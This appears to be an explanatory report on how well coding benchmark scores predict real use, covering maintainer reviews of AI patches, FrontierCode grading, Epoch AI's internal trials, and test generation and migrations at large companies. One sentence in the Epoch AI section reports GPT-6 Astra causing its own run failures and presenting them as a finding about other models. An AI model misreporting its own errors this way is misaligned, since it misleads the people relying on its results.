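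The `pwd` command, which prints the current folder, shows what such tests can miss. The C version has a backup method for when the operating system's own function fails, for instance because the path is too long. This method moves up through the folders one at a time. A competing system, SmartC2Rust, replaced all of this with one call to a standard Rust function and still passed both tests. Yao and colleagues report that SpeC2Rust kept the backup method, and they credit the specification for this. When they removed the specification step, seven of the eight projects still compiled, but they passed only 25% of their tests on average.

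RustPrint uses documentation in a similar way. It documents the C project, translates from the documentation, and then documents the Rust version. Differences between the two sets of documents point to missing features, which an agent adds. In a model-based comparison of the documents, RustPrint with GPT-5.4 preserved 97.8% of the documented features and Claude Code preserved 48.9%. But RustPrint uses the same kind of comparison to guide its repairs, so the measure favours it. Its 99.4% pass rate on Claude Code's tests is better evidence, although those tests may leave out features that Claude Code lost.

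RustPrint's eight projects have between 11,000 and 84,000 lines. Agents on RepoMod-Bench often failed most tests on projects of this size. RustPrint's newer model and its use of documentation may both have helped it do better. But the projects also differ, and RustPrint's results come from tests that AI agents translated, while RepoMod-Bench's hidden tests come from the original developers. Running RustPrint on RepoMod-Bench's C projects would show how much of the improvement remains under independent tests.

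## What the scores say about practical use

A project's maintainers may send back a patch that passes every hidden test, because they also consider whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. A resolve rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a project could merge four out of five of a model's patches.

### Maintainers review the patches

In March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a study in which four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for their own projects. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025.

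METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it was at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told their source, and either accepted each one or requested changes. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

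The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this rate as a measure of the noise in maintainers' decisions and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50% of the human baseline. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

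The models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, but maintainers would have merged patches for only about 21%, or 31% after the adjustment. The gap after the adjustment averaged 24.2 percentage points. A positive number in the table's third column means that the gap grew over time, with test scores rising faster than acceptance by maintainers. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison | Gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points per year |
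|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, not adjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led when released, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the evidence that it is growing is weak. The main estimate of growth isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the gap seemed to shrink on scikit-learn.

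The standard error also understates the uncertainty in the size of the adjusted gap, because METR's calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline rests on 47 patches and has a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points. An acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 62% if the baseline were 55%, and to 42% if it were 81%.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the problem properly, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Better tests might have caught the first two kinds of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

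The gap remains even when patches are allowed minor flaws, so maintainers' strictness about final details doesn't explain it. The maintainers also rated how close each patch came to being mergeable. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, about 85% of the human patches passed, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the tasks in Verified don't vary much in length.

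Unlike in ordinary reviews, the maintainers worked without the projects' automated checks, which couldn't run on the old code. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that models are incapable of writing mergeable patches.

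Readers also can't subtract 24 points from a current score to estimate how many patches a project would merge. The best model in METR's study passed the tests on about 66% of these issues, while leading models now pass more than 95% of Verified. Newer models may also write cleaner patches, but the study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Good patches among the failures

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, which assumes that the tests rarely reject a patch maintainers would accept. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

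This seems to conflict with the audits of Verified, including OpenAI's, which found unfair tests in more than half of the difficult tasks it reviewed. Part of the difference is that the audits checked whether a test demanded something the issue left open, while METR checked whether a maintainer would merge the patch. A patch that fails because of an unfair test may still be badly written, and METR's maintainers accepted fewer than half of the patches that passed. If the tests had been unfair on five of the 27 issues, the maintainers might have accepted patches for only about two of those five.

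The sample is also too small to rule out a much higher rate. One issue in 27 is 3.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. The adjusted gap would shrink by about 2 points if maintainers would accept 3.7% of all failed patches, and by about 12 points, or half, if they would accept 19%. The assumption could therefore have exaggerated the gap considerably, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

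### Grading patches as a maintainer would

METR's method requires maintainers to review every new patch. FrontierCode instead has them write down their standards in advance, so that tests, other programs and a language model can apply them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers who maintain those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

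| What the grader checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests |
| Existing features still work, and the code meets the project's build and style rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The model's own tests are meaningful | They must fail on the original code |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
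| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model applies the maintainer's written criteria |

Overly strict tests are a known problem in this kind of grading, so on complex tasks a language model may adapt the hidden tests to the names and wording in the patch. A patch then wouldn't fail just because it called a function something other than `get_annotation`. But a mistake in adapting the tests could let an incorrect patch through. The check on the model's own tests is lenient by itself, since a test can fail on the original code for a reason unrelated to the bug.

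One task comes from a C++ program that checks data files. The model has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that starts every warning in the same way, and use it throughout the program. With a shortened message, the maintainer's preferred code looks like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "References may break.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this instead:

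```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "References may break.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so a test that checks only the output gives the same result for both. In the second version, only the first line goes through the new function. If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second line would still appear on the screen. The maintainer considered this serious enough to block a merge.

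The maintainers decide which criteria a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that misses any of these blockers scores zero. Any other patch is scored by the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as style. To find weak or overly strict criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution and then writes a valid alternative to the reference solution. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them.

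### How to read a FrontierCode score

The results depend heavily on which tasks an evaluator includes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which works out to about 87% on the easiest 50.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The article gives Claude Opus 4.8's FrontierCode score as 13.4%, so the FrontierCode figures appear to come from the hardest 50 tasks. The 51-point difference therefore reflects harder problems as well as higher standards, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would reject 51% of Fable 5's SWE-bench Pro patches.

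Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new set of tasks released in October. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. The new version also emphasizes thoroughness more, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't mention but a developer could infer from the code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the model should fix both.

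| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The models' scores differ much more on the new tasks. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

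A patch that meets every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria, so the share of mergeable patches is at least as high as the score. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% therefore means that it met all the blockers at least 49.1% of the time.

Thoroughness is also open to dispute. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified counted tests for unrequested behaviour as faults, whereas FrontierCode deliberately grades some unrequested behaviour if a model could reasonably infer it. FrontierCode also penalises changes outside the task's scope, so a model has to judge whether fixing a second function is thorough or excessive, and two experienced maintainers could disagree about that.

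The standard may be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle errors in the merged versions.

Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, so it benefits from evidence that ordinary benchmarks miss important parts of the job. It has kept the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes its claims hard to check. One of those claims is an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro. Lu and colleagues describe this in one place as a lower rate of wrong acceptances and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in its catalogue of benchmarks, labels that version "Not enough info".

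### Measuring code quality with software

Automatic tools can check some aspects of code quality without a maintainer's judgement. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks, using two of these tools. CodeQL searches code for known patterns that can cause security, reliability or maintenance problems. CodeScene rates how easy the code's structure is to maintain.

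In July 2026, Sun and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek V3.2 with DeepSeek R1. The newer models solved more tasks. For a fair comparison of quality, they looked at the tasks that both models in a pair had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek, and found no consistent improvement. Opus 4.6's patches used about 2% more memory than Sonnet 4's when the tests ran, but that difference is close to the normal variation between runs.

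The study's CodeQL comparison had little chance of detecting an improvement in code quality. CodeQL gave both models' patches the same result on 66 of the 71 Claude tasks. Even if it had rated the newer model's patch better on all five remaining tasks, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out tasks that only the newer model solved, which account for its higher resolve rate.

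CodeQL may also be a poor guide to what maintainers want. It reported more problems after 50.5% of the human reference patches, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. If this reflected overall code quality, the models would be writing much better code than the projects' own developers. CodeScene's results for the two groups were closer, with a decline in code quality after 19.6% of the human patches and 16% to 26% of the models'. METR's maintainers noticed better code quality in Claude Sonnet 4.5's work than in Claude Opus 4's, so people may see improvements that these tools miss.

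### Epoch AI's own work

Most software work also involves tasks with no reported bug and no agreed solution. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

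Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

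In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ considerably on a particular organisation's work.

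These results may make the models look less useful than they are. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The organization now partly automates that step in its daily work. If an evaluation drops tasks once models can do them, its scores will reflect only the tasks that remain difficult. The results are also weak evidence about code repair, because the evaluation has so few tasks and only some of them involve software.

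### Generated tests at Meta

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds tests to existing suites. It keeps only tests that compile, pass reliably and increase coverage. In a trial on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage.

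Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations during events held to improve tests, but those recommendations included only tests that had survived the filters. If the acceptance rate could be combined with the survival rate, engineers would have accepted about 18% of all the tests the model wrote. That low yield may not matter much to a team that can generate tests cheaply and filter them automatically. However, the tool improved only 11.5% of the classes it was applied to.

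Meta also tried generating tests to catch specific faults instead of to increase coverage. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system in which a language model adds a fault related to a particular concern, such as a privacy leak. The system then tries to write a test that catches the fault. ACH produced 9,095 mutants (versions of the code with an added fault) and 571 tests from 10,795 classes in Meta's Android apps.

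Engineers again accepted 73% of the tests, but they judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy. They found many of the others useful for different reasons, such as covering code that had no tests. So a tool can have a high acceptance rate even when it often misses its stated aim. In both projects, engineers had to read each proposed test and decide whether to keep it. Benchmark scores for coverage or mutants caught don't include the time this takes.

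### Code migrations at Google, Amazon and Stripe

The best-documented migrations in companies keep the same programming language, so they are easier than most benchmark translations. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over 12 months. The work involved changing identifiers from 32-bit to 64-bit integers. A program found places that might need changing, and a language model wrote the edits.

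The developers submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits. The language model generated 69% of the edits, and the developers made the other 29,000 or so. They estimated that the whole process took half as long as earlier manual migrations. This estimate is more useful than the share of code the model wrote because it includes the work left for people. The developers were comparing with their own past projects, though, and no separate group did the same migrations by hand.

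Amazon has reported even larger savings from using a tool to upgrade its software to newer versions of Java. In August 2024, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that upgrading an application had typically taken 50 developer-days and now took a few hours. Developers accepted 79% of the generated changes without further edits. Amazon sells the tool, and upgrades between versions of one language follow fairly predictable rules.

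More recent accounts describe bigger jobs in less detail. Anthropic relays a report from Stripe, a payments company, that Claude Fable 5 completed a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby code in one day, and that the work would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in sharing good results. A team considering a similar project would also need to know how long engineers spent planning, checking and correcting the migration.

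### Testing a model on a team's own code

A team can get a more relevant result by having a model redo changes that the team's developers have already made. The team can take most of the method from METR's study and avoid some of the study's limitations, because its own automated checks still work.

1. Choose a random sample of recent changes, including ones that had no tests. Changes that are newer than the model are best, to avoid contamination.
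2. Restore the code to its state before each change. Give the model the original request, but remove later versions of the code and block access to them.
3. Run the model in the coding tool that the team would use, with the same instructions and settings, since the scaffold can affect the result.
4. Run the project's tests and style checks on each patch.
5. Mix the model's patches with the original human ones. Ask developers who didn't write the originals to review them without knowing the source.
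6. Record each decision and the reason for it, along with the time spent on review and any corrections.

The human patches show how strict the reviewers are. If the reviewers accept only 70% of changes that the team once merged, a 60% acceptance rate for the model looks much better than it would on its own. Reviewers may recognise some of the human patches, so recent changes from another part of the team are preferable.

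The time records matter because models with the same acceptance rate can save developers a lot of work or almost none. Suppose a model attempts 40 changes. Reviewers accept 22 as they are, 10 need 20 minutes of corrections each, and developers rewrite the other 8. Reviewing a model's patch takes 30 minutes, and reviewing a colleague's takes 15. The table uses these invented figures to compare two kinds of work.

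| | Changes that take 90 minutes to write | Changes that take 30 minutes to write |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the model's 40 patches | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Correcting 10 patches | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Rewriting and reviewing 8 patches | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| Total with the model | 37.3 hours | 29.3 hours |
| Total without the model | 70 hours | 30 hours |

The model nearly halves the work on longer changes but saves less than an hour on the shorter ones, not counting the price of the model. If reviews took slightly longer, the team would lose time by using it on the shorter changes. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers did work more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could already resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

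Forty changes are enough to reveal a large benefit or a serious problem, but not to measure the acceptance rate precisely. If reviewers accept 22 of 40 patches, the rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±15 points. A team choosing between two tools should try both on the same changes and look at the ones where the results differ.

The same approach works for test writing and code translation. To evaluate generated tests, a team can put back bugs it has already fixed and count how many the tests catch, while reviewers judge whether the tests are worth maintaining. Before a migration, the team can translate one small but typical component and run the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs. It can then use the time developers spend investigating differences and correcting the new version to estimate how long the rest will take, although larger components are likely to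 take more work per line.
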